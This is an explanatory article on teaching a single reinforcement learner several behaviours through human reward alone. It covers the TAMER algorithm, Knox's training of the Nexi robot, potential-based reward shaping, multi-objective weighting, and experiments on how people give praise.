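# Teaching one learner several distinct behaviours by human reward alone, with the learning algorithm unchanged

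## The claim, and how it differs from reward shaping and multi-objective training

Training by human reward teaches a machine a behaviour without programming it in. A person watches the machine act and signals approval or disapproval, often with two buttons, and the machine adjusts what it does next. The question is whether a person can teach one machine several distinct behaviours this way without changing the learning algorithm.

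The method uses reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from numerical rewards. At each moment the learner is in some state (the situation as it perceives it) and takes an action. Its policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. Normally a programmer writes a reward function that returns a number after every action. With human reward, a person called the trainer gives the number instead, usually positive for approval and negative for disapproval.

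Most reinforcement learners also weigh later rewards against immediate ones. They try to maximize R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where R₁ is the next reward, R₂ is the one after it, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 at R₃ counts as 8.1, and with γ = 0, only the next reward counts.

### One rule, two tables of rewards

For example, a robot might have a ball on its left or right (two states) and be able to turn left or right (two actions). One trainer wants it to face the ball, and another wants it to look away.

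| State | Action | Reward for "face the ball" | Reward for "look away" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball on left | Turn left | +1 | −1 |
| Ball on left | Turn right | −1 | +1 |
| Ball on right | Turn left | −1 | +1 |
| Ball on right | Turn right | +1 | −1 |

The learner keeps an estimate for each of the four rows, starting at 0. After each reward h it moves the estimate for what it has just done halfway towards h:

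new estimate = old estimate + ½ × (h − old estimate)

In each state it takes the action with the higher estimate, and it breaks ties at random.

Suppose the ball is on the left and the robot, which has had no feedback yet, turns right. A trainer who wants it to face the ball gives −1, and the estimate for turning right drops to −0.5. The estimate for turning left is still 0, which is now higher, so the robot turns left, receives +1, and that estimate rises to 0.5. With the same program, a trainer who wants the robot to look away would have given +1 for the first turn, and the robot would have kept turning right.

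Knox and Stone's *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009) presents TAMER, a method built on this pattern. TAMER learns to predict the human reward for each action in each state and takes the action with the highest prediction. The paper explains two features of the toy example. The learner can do without random experiments because disapproval is often enough to make it try something else. Its estimates need not reach the trainer's true values because the policy is right once they rank the actions as the trainer would. TAMER uses only the next reward, equivalent to setting γ = 0, on the assumption that the trainer has considered an action's long-run effects before judging it.

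### The 2013 claim and three ways to read it

In *Training a Robot via Human Feedback* (2013), Knox, Stone and Breazeal claimed the first demonstration that a person can train multiple behaviours through human feedback "without algorithmic modifications". Knox had used TAMER to teach five behaviours to a robot called Nexi. The abstract states the claim more broadly than the rest of the paper does. In the introduction, the three researchers credit Isbell and colleagues, who built a chat agent called Cobot, with showing the potential for this kind of personalisation in an online virtual world, and claim to be first only for robots and for TAMER.

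The 2013 claim is an empirical one about a real person training a real machine. In theory it can look almost trivial, because the four-row learner above will learn whichever table it is given, and Knox and Stone had already written in 2009 that a trainer could teach any behaviour the learner's model can represent. In practice, people respond late, and Knox and Stone suspected that they also raise their standards as the learner improves, so that the same action earns less approval than before. The claim therefore had to be tested, and its value depends on what the learner had to do in the experiment.

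That depends in turn on what "several behaviours" means. In separate training, the algorithm starts each behaviour with its estimates at zero and the trainer switches from one table to the other, so no learner has to hold two behaviours. Knox and colleagues describe their five behaviours as "independently taught", which fits this reading.

Joint retention is a stricter requirement. One learner must acquire several behaviours and still be able to perform the earlier ones after learning the later ones. The toy robot fails at this almost at once. After it learns to face the ball, its estimates with the ball on the left are 0.5 for turning left and −0.5 for turning right. The trainer then begins to teach it to look away. The robot turns left, receives −1, and the estimate for turning left falls to −0.25. That is still the higher estimate, so the robot turns left again, receives another −1, and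 the estimate falls to −0.625. Turning right then has the higher estimate, so the robot turns right, receives +1, and that estimate rises to 0.25. Three rewards have erased the old behaviour in that state. The update rule worked as designed, but the two behaviours need different values for the same two estimates.

The remedy is a perceptible cue that indicates which behaviour the trainer wants now. If a lamp shows green for "face the ball" and red for "look away", the robot has four states and eight estimates, and training one behaviour no longer changes the estimates for the other. In a learner that generalises from one state to similar ones, a cue may separate the two behaviours less completely.

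In a third reading, one learner serves several people who want different things. If both trainers reward the toy robot at once, their signals cancel, even though each faithfully follows one column of the table. The robot could still satisfy them one at a time if it could perceive who was present, since the trainer's identity would serve as the cue. When both are present, a cue cannot help, and somebody has to decide how much weight to give each trainer's wishes.

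Success at separate training is therefore weak evidence for joint retention, and it has almost no bearing on conflicts between people.

### What has to stay fixed

"Learning algorithm" here means the update rule, its settings (such as the ½ above), the input features and the set of actions. The algorithm is unchanged if all of these stay the same from one behaviour to the next. The estimates the algorithm produces are not part of it, so wiping them between behaviours does not change the algorithm.

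Features and actions belong on the list because a designer can do much of the teaching through them. If the toy robot senses only the distance to the ball, neither table can be taught, because the robot cannot tell left from right. A designer who then swaps in the ball's direction for one particular behaviour has supplied by hand the distinction that behaviour depends on. Deleting an action that the new behaviour never uses is a similar shortcut, because the trainer no longer has to discourage it. A cue, such as the lamp's colour, is also a feature, so it has to be among the inputs from the start, even while the trainer is teaching the first behaviour and the colour never changes.

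Knox and colleagues say that they changed only the reward "(and trainer interaction with its environment)" to teach the different behaviours. The trainer moved the object to which the robot responded. Reward was therefore the only judgement the robot received, but the trainer also influenced what it learned by choosing which states it met. In the toy case, a trainer who always holds the ball on the left teaches nothing about what to do when it is on the right. The researchers also refined their implementation, including how long each action lasted, during the day on which they recorded the sessions. Whether the algorithm was unchanged across all five behaviours therefore depends partly on what they altered and when.

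### Reward shaping: a second signal beside a task reward

Reward shaping also changes the reward and leaves the algorithm alone, so it is easy to confuse with teaching by human reward alone. In shaping, a task reward R already exists, but it may be too rare to learn from quickly, like a single reward at the end of a maze. The designer adds a second term F to guide the learner along the way. The learner trains on R + F, but the designer still judges it on R alone (Bahrpeyma, 2026, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*).

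F can change which behaviour earns the most reward. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) give a small example without discounting. A bicycle moves along a chain of four positions towards a goal. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. The designer adds 3 for every move in the right direction. A move forward now gives 2 and a move back gives −1, so the pair gives a net reward of 1, and a learner that shuttles back and forth forever will collect more reward than one that finishes. Randløv and Alstrøm met this problem in practice in 1998, when their simulated bicycle rode in circles around its starting point.

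The paper from which Klassen's slides take their title and their argument supplies the cure. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that a bonus is safe if it has the form

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the state the learner leaves, s′ is the state it enters, and Φ, the potential, is any function that assigns a number to each state. In Klassen's chain the potentials of the four positions are 0, 3, 6 and 9. A move forward still earns 2, but a move back now costs 4. The pair loses 2, exactly as it did before anyone added a bonus.

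The general argument is short. Over two steps from s₀ through s₁ to s₂, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀)

The potential of the middle state cancels, and over a longer path the potentials of all the states between the first and the last cancel too. After T steps the total bonus is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the task never ends, the first term shrinks to zero, provided that γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. If the task ends, designers set the potential of the final state to zero. Either way, only −Φ(s₀) is left, and it doesn't depend on what the learner did. The bonus therefore shifts every policy's total reward from a given starting state by the same amount, so the best policy remains the best. Ng, Harada and Russell also showed that no other kind of added bonus guarantees this without more knowledge of the environment.

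The guarantee covers only which policy is best, so a learner may still find that policy slowly or not at all. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained agents to cross small grid worlds and changed only the reward signal between conditions. On a grid with a strip of lava, a potential based on the shortest walkable path sped up learning, while one based on straight-line distance made no detectable difference. They also tried a bonus that rewarded progress without penalizing retreat, which is not potential-based, and no agent learned the task in 20 runs.

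A shaping term is supposed to leave the best policy unchanged, but the 2013 claim needs human reward to change it, because the same algorithm must end up with different policies. If there is no task reward, R is zero everywhere and all policies are equally good. Adding any bonus of the safe form, with the learner's own γ, shifts every policy's total by −Φ(s₀), so the policies remain equally good and the bonus favours neither facing the ball nor looking away.

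Knox and Stone removed the environment's reward, R, from TAMER so that the trainer alone would determine which policy is best. The human signal therefore has no R to preserve. Bahrpeyma makes the same point about learned rewards that stand in for a task reward, where "the original best policy is unchanged" has no defined meaning unless someone explicitly links the two. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2020) covers both systems that add human feedback, F, to a task reward, as R + F, and systems in which human feedback is the only reward. Only the feedback-only systems bear directly on the claim, because in the others the task reward also steers the learner.

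The older vocabulary is confusing because "shaping" has two meanings. Knox and his co-authors called their technique "interactive shaping", taking the word from animal training, where B. F. Skinner used it for rewarding closer and closer approximations to the desired behaviour. Knox and Stone say in a footnote that reinforcement-learning researchers more often reserve the word for merging a bonus with the environment's reward, which TAMER does not do. In their papers "interactive shaping" means teaching by human reward, and the theorem about potentials does not apply to it.

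### Several objectives at once

Multi-objective training also gives a single learner several aims. In *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Mannion, Devlin, Mason and colleagues (2017) define the reward as a vector with one number for each objective. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual goal as finding the Pareto front, the set of policies that no other policy dominates. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one.

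Ordinary algorithms need a single reward, so a common step is to combine several rewards in a sum with fixed weights, r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists as an advantage that any standard single-reward method can then do the learning. However, the sum loses information. Suppose the two trainers of the toy robot each give one number. With the ball on the left, turning left yields (+1, −1) and turning right yields (−1, +1). With equal weights both come to 0, and so does (0, 0), the reward when neither trainer minds what happens, so the learner cannot distinguish sharp disagreement from complete indifference. The basic TAMER algorithm would learn nothing in any of these cases, because it skips its update when the reward is zero. Changing the weights to 0.6 and 0.4 gives +0.2 for turning left and −0.2 for turning right, which resolves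 the disagreement by always favouring the first trainer.

Weighting the objectives can also fail to select a compromise policy. Suppose three policies earn totals of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). For any weights that sum to 1, the third scores 0.4 and the better of the other two scores at least 0.5, so no weighting selects the third. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* cites a result that limits this problem: across all policies that depend only on the current state, the achievable totals form a convex set, and each point on its front can be reached with some choice of weights. If those policies may act partly at random, a mixture of the two extremes can average (0.5, 0.5), which beats the compromise on both objectives. Still, *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) reports tests in which a weighted-sum learner, given 11 different weightings, missed solutions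 in the non-convex parts of the front, while a method that kept the objectives separate found most of them. A likely reason is that a learner that always takes its top-rated action does not mix policies.

Knox's trainer wanted one behaviour at a time, rather than a trade-off between several, and sent a single number as feedback each time. A +1 for facing an object is identical to a +1 for turning away from it, so only the trainer knows which behaviour he is teaching.

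## The robot Nexi: five behaviours taught with two buttons

Nexi is a humanoid robot that drives on two powered wheels. In the 2013 experiment, Knox trained it with a presentation remote. One button sent a reward of +1 and another sent −1. A third switched learning on and off, so he could watch the robot perform without teaching it. A fourth switched learning off and made the robot stand still, which he could use if it was about to drive into something.

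Infrared motion-capture cameras tracked the robot and a movable object, which the researchers call the training artifact. The learner received only two features computed from their positions, the distance in metres from the robot to the object and the angle in radians between the direction the robot faced and the direction of the object. The robot could turn left, turn right, move forward or stay still. A turn lasted 2.5 seconds and the other actions 1.5 seconds each. At the speeds Knox and colleagues give, one step forward covered at most 11 centimetres and one turn about 21 degrees, so Nexi needed at least 20 seconds to turn halfway round.

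The researchers had already tried TAMER on Nexi with a looser set-up. Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2012), in *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended*, reported its first use on a robot, after several simulated tasks. Nexi could then also move backward, and the cameras tracked the trainer instead of an object. The researchers taught the physical robot to face the trainer and, separately, to keep its distance from the trainer along a line. For the first behaviour they gave the learner only the angle, and for the second only the distance. Following the trainer and avoiding the trainer needed both features, and they taught those two behaviours only in simulation. (A short demonstration paper from the following March, Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013), in *Teaching Agents with Human Feedback*, lists following and avoidance as behaviours taught on Nexi, without adding that in 2012 the researchers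 had taught them only in simulation. That may reflect later work or just loose wording.)

In 2012 the researchers chose inputs to suit each behaviour, so they did part of the teaching themselves. In 2013 they used the same two features and four actions for all five behaviours, which is the main reason the later experiment is better evidence for the claim.

### From a button press to an action

TAMER credits each button press to recent actions, uses the results to predict the trainer's reward, and takes the action with the highest predicted reward.

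Credit comes first because people are slow. By the time a trainer has seen a movement, judged it and pressed a button, the robot may be doing something else. In 2009 Knox and Stone defined the credit for a time step as the probability that the trainer meant that step:

credit = ∫ f(x) dx, taken over the step

where x is the number of seconds before the press and f is the assumed distribution of the trainer's delay. They gave f no weight below 0.2 seconds, on the grounds that people cannot respond faster than that. On Nexi, f was flat between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds and zero elsewhere. Each press therefore refers to a window 0.6 seconds long, and a step's credit is the fraction of the window that it fills.

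Suppose Nexi stops turning and starts to move forward, and Knox presses +1 0.4 seconds after the change. The window runs from 0.8 to 0.2 seconds before the press. Its first 0.4 seconds fall in the turn and its last 0.2 seconds in the forward movement, so the turn receives two-thirds of the reward and the forward movement one-third. If he had waited until 0.8 seconds after the change, the forward movement would have received all of it. The shortest action lasts 1.5 seconds, so the reward from one press is never split between more than two steps.

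A step's label is the sum of the shares that reach it, so several quick presses produce a larger label than one press does. The maps of learned reward that Knox and colleagues published suggest that Knox pressed several times in quick succession. Their colour scales run to "3 or more" for one behaviour and "5 or more" for the other four, and a model that averages labels could not predict more than 1 if every label came from a single press.

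The second stage predicts reward. In the 2009 experiments, TAMER adjusted the weights of a linear formula after each press. On Nexi, it stored each step as an example with its distance, angle, action and label. To predict the reward for an action, it averaged the labels of the stored examples of that action in which the object's position was most similar to its current one. This is the k-nearest-neighbours method, where k is the number of examples averaged. Each action had its own store, so disapproval of moving forward did not affect the prediction for turning.

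The software rescales both features so that the lowest value seen in training becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, then measures similarity by straight-line distance, d. The number of neighbours, k, is the square root of the number of examples for that action, rounded down, so it is one for up to three examples, two for four to eight, and three for nine to fifteen. A single mistaken press therefore matters less as the number of examples grows.

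Finally, the method shrinks each neighbour's label towards zero according to its distance:

prediction = (1/k) × Σ label × max(1 − d/2, 1/(1 + 5d))

Suppose Nexi has nine examples of moving forward. The square root of 9 is 3, so the nearest three count.

| Label | Distance d | 1 − d/2 | 1/(1 + 5d) | Label after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.67 | +0.95 |
| +1 | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.50 | +0.90 |
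| −1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.29 | −0.75 |

The sum is 1.10, and a third of that is about 0.37. A plain average of the labels would have been 0.33, so here the shrinkage moves the result slightly towards the labels of the two closer examples.

The first factor is the larger of the two at every distance up to 1.8, and two points inside the rescaled range are at most 1.41 apart. The second factor can therefore matter only when the object is well outside the positions the robot met in training.

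The researchers added the shrinkage so that early disapproval of an action would not count fully against it in every situation. If Knox disapproves of the first forward movement, k is 1 and an unmodified method would predict −1 for moving forward wherever the object was. With shrinkage, the prediction is still close to −1 when the object is near where it was when he pressed the button, but it weakens to −0.5 at a distance of 1.

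In the third stage Nexi takes the action with the highest prediction. If the predictions are 0.37 for moving forward, −0.2 for each turn and 0 for staying still, which it has never tried, it moves forward. When actions tie, it repeats its previous action. At the start all four predictions are 0, so it picks an action at random and repeats it until the first press. The toy robot in the previous section broke ties at random. Nexi repeats its action because each time a physical robot changes action, a press can be credited to the wrong step, and repetition keeps these changes rare.

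TAMER sets the discount factor γ to 0, so Nexi chooses each action without regard to what happens afterwards. To teach Nexi to approach an object behind it, a trainer has to reward the turns as well as the arrival. If he pressed +1 only when Nexi reached the object, it would learn to stay there but not how to get there. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) notes more generally that TAMER ends up with a bad policy when the trainer's rewards do not already take the future into account. In their demonstration paper, Knox and colleagues concede that the trainer must "micromanage" the learner.

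Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, found that all the earlier projects they reviewed also discounted future reward steeply. Most used a γ from 0.7 to 0.9, while learners with a programmed reward rarely use less than 0.9. One project used 0.99, but its steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for about 13% of its value.

The learner's short-sightedness probably helped with teaching several behaviours. In the researchers' own user studies, far-sighted learning from human reward went wrong in many tasks that stop at a goal and did much better in tasks that continue indefinitely. With a far-sighted learner, the designer would therefore have to think about how each new behaviour ends. With γ = 0, the trainer's approval determines which action the robot learns in each state, whether or not the behaviour has an end point.

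### Five behaviours from the same two numbers

Knox taught Nexi the following:

- **Go to:** turn to face the object, approach it and stop just in front of it.
- **Keep conversational distance:** approach the object but stop about two feet (60 centimetres) away.
- **Look away:** turn until the object is directly behind, and never move forward.
- **Toy tantrum:** stay still while the object is near the robot's front, as if it were a toy in the robot's possession, and otherwise turn from side to side. The robot never moves forward.
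- **Magnetic control:** behave as if the object pushed the robot from behind. If the object is near the middle of its back, the robot moves forward. If the object is behind one shoulder, the robot turns so that this shoulder swings forward. Otherwise it stays still.

Three positions of the object are enough to show that these demand different actions.

| Behaviour | Object two feet straight ahead | Object close behind the left shoulder | Object close behind the back |
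|---|---|---|---|
| Go to | Move forward | Turn left | Turn |
| Keep conversational distance | Stay | Turn left | Turn |
| Look away | Turn | Turn right | Stay |
| Toy tantrum | Stay, if this counts as near | Turn | Turn |
| Magnetic control | Stay | Turn right | Move forward |

When the object is behind Nexi's left shoulder, "go to" requires a left turn (the shorter way round) and "look away" requires a right turn. When the object is behind Nexi's back, each of the robot's actions is right for some behaviour and wrong for another. No single rule for choosing an action could satisfy all five behaviours, so the rewards must have made a real difference to what Nexi learned.

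Some of the differences are larger than others. "Go to" and "keep conversational distance" are the same almost everywhere and differ only in the last two feet. Nexi also had no backward action in 2013, so keeping conversational distance meant stopping in time. If someone pushed the object closer than two feet, the robot could not simply back away to restore the distance.

All five behaviours are also rules that assign an action to each combination of distance and angle. Toy tantrum doesn't require Nexi to remember which way it last turned. If Nexi has learned to turn right when the object is on one side of a certain angle and left when it is on the other, it can swing back and forth across that angle. No pattern of rewards could have taught a behaviour such as "circle the object twice and then stop", because distance and angle do not show how many circles the robot has completed. The fixed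 set of features therefore allowed many behaviours, but only ones that react to the object's current position.

### A day of training, including the failures

The researchers recorded all the sessions in a single day. The University of Texas at Austin's *Videos of Nexi being trained with TAMER* lists them in order. Knox successfully taught "go to", then failed three times to teach "magnetic control". He next succeeded with "keep conversational distance" and "look away", returned to "magnetic control" and succeeded, and finished with "toy tantrum".

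Knox and colleagues attribute nearly all the failures to problems with what they call transparency, where the trainer believed the robot was in one situation, or performing one action, while the learner recorded another. The most common cause was lost tracking. When the object left the cameras' range, the software kept using its last known position, and Knox did not notice.

In magnetic control, a frozen position can teach Nexi the opposite of the intended behaviour. Suppose the object was close behind Nexi when the cameras lost it, and Knox has since carried it round to the front. Nexi should now stay still, but it moves forward because the frozen position still places the object behind it. Knox reasonably presses −1. TAMER then stores an example in which moving forward with the object behind earned disapproval, even though Nexi should move forward when the object is there.

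The researchers added an alarm that sounded whenever the cameras could not find the object, so the trainer would know when not to trust his own view of the situation. The alarm did not affect the learner's calculations. Knox then taught the remaining four behaviours in four consecutive sessions.

The other mismatch came at the start of an action. Nexi needed time to accelerate after each change, so the learner's clock started a new action before a person could see it. Suppose the software has switched from turning to moving forward, but the robot visibly turns for another half a second. If Knox disapproves of what he sees, his press may come when the whole credit window falls within the forward movement, and the learner then applies his disapproval of the turn to the forward movement. The researchers therefore set turns to 2.5 seconds and the other actions to 1.5 seconds, long enough for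 the trainer to see each action and respond to it.

The table below gives the times for the five successful sessions, in the order Knox taught them. Active training time excludes periods when he had switched learning off.

| Behaviour | Active training (minutes) | Whole session (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Go to | 27.3 | 38.5 |
| Keep conversational distance | 9.5 | 11.4 |
| Look away | 5.9 | 7.9 |
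| Magnetic control | 7.3 | 16.4 |
| Toy tantrum | 4.7 | 6.9 |

These are short training times for a physical robot. *Toy tantrum* took 4.7 minutes of active training, or about 110 to 190 actions at 1.5 to 2.5 seconds each. The four later behaviours together took 27.4 minutes, almost exactly as long as *go to* alone.

For the last four behaviours, Knox had the alarm, another half-day of practice, and a way of giving rewards that the researchers describe as "anecdotally superior". Any of these could explain the difference, and the trainer may well have improved rather than the robot. We therefore can't conclude that Nexi became a faster learner, or that go to is the hardest of the five behaviours.

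The table also leaves out failed sessions, and Knox and colleagues do not report how many there were or how long they lasted, so the success rate is unknown. The three videos of failed sessions all show magnetic control, which Knox later taught in 7.3 active minutes. This supports the researchers' explanation that problems with the tracking, rather than the behaviour itself, caused the failures, although Knox had also gained experience in between.

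### How well the experiment supports the claim

Knox and colleagues made adjustments during the day that leave some doubt about whether the algorithm stayed the same. They changed the length of actions, the effects of the chosen actions, and how the robot's perceptions reached the trainer. The alarm was a change of the last kind and did not alter the algorithm. But the length and effects of actions are part of the action set, and the researchers do not say whether they changed these before or after Knox taught "go to".

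The safest reading is that Knox taught four behaviours in a row with what appears to be one fixed algorithm, and a fifth earlier that day with a version that may have had slightly different actions. This weakens the evidence only slightly, because the changes made the robot easier to read whatever the trainer was teaching, and nothing suggests that the researchers tuned them to one behaviour, as they had done with the features in 2012. Four behaviours would also be enough to show that one learner can be taught several behaviours without changing the algorithm.

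Moving the object, the trainer's second means of influence, may have mattered more. The nearest-neighbours model has examples only from positions the robot has been in, and Knox largely decided which ones those were. Nexi takes 20 seconds to turn halfway round, so it would not visit many positions by itself in five minutes. The researchers had remarked in 2012 that a bad action on Nexi also wastes the time needed to get back to where it was. By moving the object, the trainer can recreate the earlier situation himself and go straight to the positions in which the robot still makes mistakes. Knox could do this in all five sessions, and it is a sensible way to teach.

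There is also little measurement of how well Nexi performed after training. For Tetris, Knox and Stone could count the lines that a trained player cleared, which averaged about 66 by the third game, but the Nexi experiment has no comparable score. Its evidence consists of videos, training times and maps of predicted reward, and Knox both set the target behaviours and did the training. When he let the robot perform after training, the object always ended up in a position where the robot should stay still, which fits the intended behaviours but is not a difficult test. Each behaviour also had only one successful session, so we can't tell how often a second attempt would have worked.

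Knox did not test whether Nexi could retain several behaviours together, and Nexi could not have told from the distance or the angle which one he wanted. If he had moved from "go to" to "look away" without clearing the stored examples, the old labels would have remained in the averages, because the model selects neighbours by how close they are, regardless of age. Old approval for turning towards the object would have continued to influence Nexi until enough new disapproval had built up around it. Knox and Stone argued in 2014 that a model of human reward should give more weight to recent examples, because trainers' standards are thought to change, but the version on Nexi did not do this. Doing so would have made the switch to "look away" faster, but Nexi would also have lost "go to" sooner. A later experiment with a TurtleBot robot, two sections below, shows what can happen when one TAMER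 learner has to go through several behaviours in turn.

The largest gap in the 2013 experiment is the choice of trainer. The trainer, Knox, had helped to invent TAMER, so he knew about the credit window and what a button press would do. In the MIT Media Lab's publicity, *Training a Robot using Positive and Negative Reinforcement* presents the project as a system for "ordinary, non-technical users", and the video description *#69 TAMER* states that "a technically unskilled user can teach a robot tasks". The experiment provides no evidence for either statement, because no such user took part.

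Laypeople have trained TAMER in simulation. In 2009 nine people trained it to play Tetris and nineteen trained it to drive a simulated car out of a valley. At least a quarter of the trainers in each task could not program. The experimenters told the trainers which score to maximise, but nothing about the features or the algorithm. In the car task, the four trainers without a background in computer science did as well as the other fifteen, or marginally better. These experiments showed that laypeople can teach a learner a task they are given. They did not test whether laypeople can teach one algorithm several behaviours of their own choosing, as Knox, an expert, did.

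Knox and colleagues wrote that work with many trainers and in other kinds of task would be critical for establishing how general their findings were. They also expected that a far-sighted learner would eventually reduce the trainer's burden by letting the trainer reward goals as well as individual actions.

Their 2012 report gives one reason to expect that other people would find Nexi harder to train. In informal tests, the researchers had noticed that trainers sometimes respond to what they think a robot is about to do, much as someone shouts at a child who is walking towards a busy street. TAMER's window covers only the past, so it would credit such a warning to whatever the robot had just done, which might have been correct. To address this, they built a prototype in which Nexi named its next action aloud while still performing the current one, and the trainer had two extra buttons for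 approving or disapproving of that next action. They had not yet compared training with and without this addition, and in the 2013 experiment Knox used only the two ordinary buttons.

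## What people mean by a reward: experiments with human trainers

Unlike Knox, most people who praise or scold a machine don't know how it learns, so a designer has to guess what they mean and build that guess into the update rule. Researchers have built algorithms on four such guesses, and experiments with human trainers suggest that none of them covers everything people do. When someone teaches several behaviours, a wrong guess that does no harm to one can ruin the next.

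### Four readings of one button press

Suppose a dog takes a step along a garden path towards the house and its owner praises it.

Standard reinforcement learning treats the praise as something to collect, and the learner tries to get as much of it as possible over time. It values a step by adding the praise for that step to the discounted value of the best that can follow:

Q(s, a) = f + γ × (highest Q in the next state)

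where f is the owner's feedback. Ho, Cushman and colleagues, in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), trace this view to theories of conditioning, in which teaching means arranging rewards so that the desired behaviour pays best. The trainer can then reward only the dog's arrival at the house and leave the learner to work out the steps.

TAMER treats the praise as a label for the step itself, roughly "that was right", and ignores any praise that might come later.

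Griffith and colleagues' Policy Shaping algorithm (2013) and SABL (Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning) treat praise as evidence about which policy the trainer wants. If the trainer judges steps correctly 80% of the time and the learner starts with even odds that a step is right, one word of praise raises the odds to 4 to 1, and a second raises them to 16 to 1. If praise is scored as +1, the average label is +1 in both cases, so it doesn't reflect the extra certainty. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi point out that methods that use feedback to correct the policy directly need a trainer who knows a nearly optimal policy.

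MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, proposed that people compare the step with what the learner usually does. They express the comparison as the advantage function:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q is the total discounted reward expected if the learner takes action a and then returns to its current policy, and V is the total expected if it follows its current policy throughout. Suppose a route through the flowerbeds is worth 0 to the owner, a detour around them 3, and the shortest clean route 4. If the dog nearly always tramples the flowers, V is about 0 and the detour deserves feedback of +3. If the dog already takes the detour, another detour deserves 0, and if it usually takes the shortest route, the detour deserves −1. Behaviour analysts teach animal trainers to give feedback in much this way, praising an imperfect action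 only while it is still an improvement. The next section describes COACH, the algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this idea.

### How praise can lead a learner in circles

Whether the learner collects praise or reads it as a label makes little difference when a task consists of one choice, such as which lever to press, but it matters when a task takes several steps.

*Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) used a garden of three by three tiles. The dog starts at the bottom left and the house is at the top right. The correct route follows a path up the left side and along the top (up, up, right, right), and the other four tiles are flowerbeds.

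Suppose the owner gives +0.5 for each correct step along the path and for leaving the flowerbeds, +1 for entering the house, and −0.5 for every other step. The correct route earns 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 2.5, and then the day is over. The dog can also walk in a loop:

| Step | Up | Up | Right | Down | Down | Left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +1.0 |

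The loop ends where it began, so the dog can repeat it. Without discounting, each extra lap adds 1 to the total reward, and a dog that wants as much praise as possible will never go inside. Randløv and Alstrøm's simulated bicycle rode in circles for the same reason, but the researchers had programmed its bonus themselves.

A shorter loop gives even more reward per step. From the tile above the start, the dog can go up, right, down and left, which also adds 1 but takes only four steps.

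Whether the dog goes home depends on the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, walking to the shorter loop and staying in it is worth about 25.4, and going straight home about 2.46. With γ = 0.9, the loop is worth 2.88 and going home 2.08, so the dog still stays out. With γ = 0.8, the loop is worth 1.63 and going home 1.73, so the dog goes home. With γ = 0, the dog takes whichever step earns the most immediate praise, which also leads it home. Steep discounting, which Knox and Stone found in all the earlier projects they reviewed, therefore keeps a learner out of some of these loops.

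People do give feedback like this. Ho and colleagues showed 39 online participants every possible step in the garden as 24 separate moves, and asked them to respond to each on a scale from an uncomfortable shock (−1) to a few treats (+1). The six steps of the loop earned an average total of +1.20, and the total was positive for 36 of the 39 participants. Participants also did not assume that dogs cannot think ahead. In Ho and colleagues' fuller 2019 analysis of this experiment, 35 of them thought a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all.

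They conclude that people use reward and punishment to communicate, not as incentives. In *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found something similar for punishment alone. People expected a harmless punishment that carried a message to work as well as a harmful one.

It is less clear what the participants were communicating. When Ho and colleagues grouped them by their feedback, 15 had praised correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 had praised any step onto the path, even one that led away from the house. A dog trying to collect as much praise as possible could then walk back and forth along the path. A learner that reads praise as a label would also have a problem, because steps in both directions get the same label and it could not tell which way to go. The researchers suggest that these participants may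 have been teaching the dog to stay on the path first and leaving the rest for later.

The loop also earns less reward later in training. In a second experiment, 37 people trained a single dog that was programmed to improve regardless of their feedback. On the eighth day it walked the six-step loop, which earned an average total of +0.67. For another 41 people, who had first watched seven days of perfect performance, the average was +0.19, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. They note that other loops could still have earned a positive total. A dog that maximised praise would probably have discovered the loop long before it performed perfectly for seven days.

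### The same move after three different histories

If praise is a label, the same action in the same place should earn roughly the same response, whatever the learner did before. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this with another virtual dog. They asked people online to train it to reach a goal as fast as possible without crossing certain cells, and told them that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. The "bad" dog walked through the forbidden cells, the "alright" dog avoided them by a needlessly long route, and the "good" dog took the shortest permitted route.

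Each participant watched the dog behave in one of these ways for two rounds and gave feedback after every step. In the third round, the dog took the "alright" route for every participant. The researchers compared the feedback on its first step, which participants gave on a scale from −50 to 50.

| Behaviour in the first two rounds | Mean feedback | Median feedback | Prediction if people compare with usual behaviour |
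|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 | Positive |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | About zero |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | Negative |

Trainers mildly praised the same step when it followed bad behaviour and disapproved of it when it followed the other two kinds of behaviour. Trainers in earlier projects had often given less feedback over time, but that may have been because they were tired. Tiredness can make feedback weaker or rarer, but it doesn't easily explain why praise would turn into disapproval.

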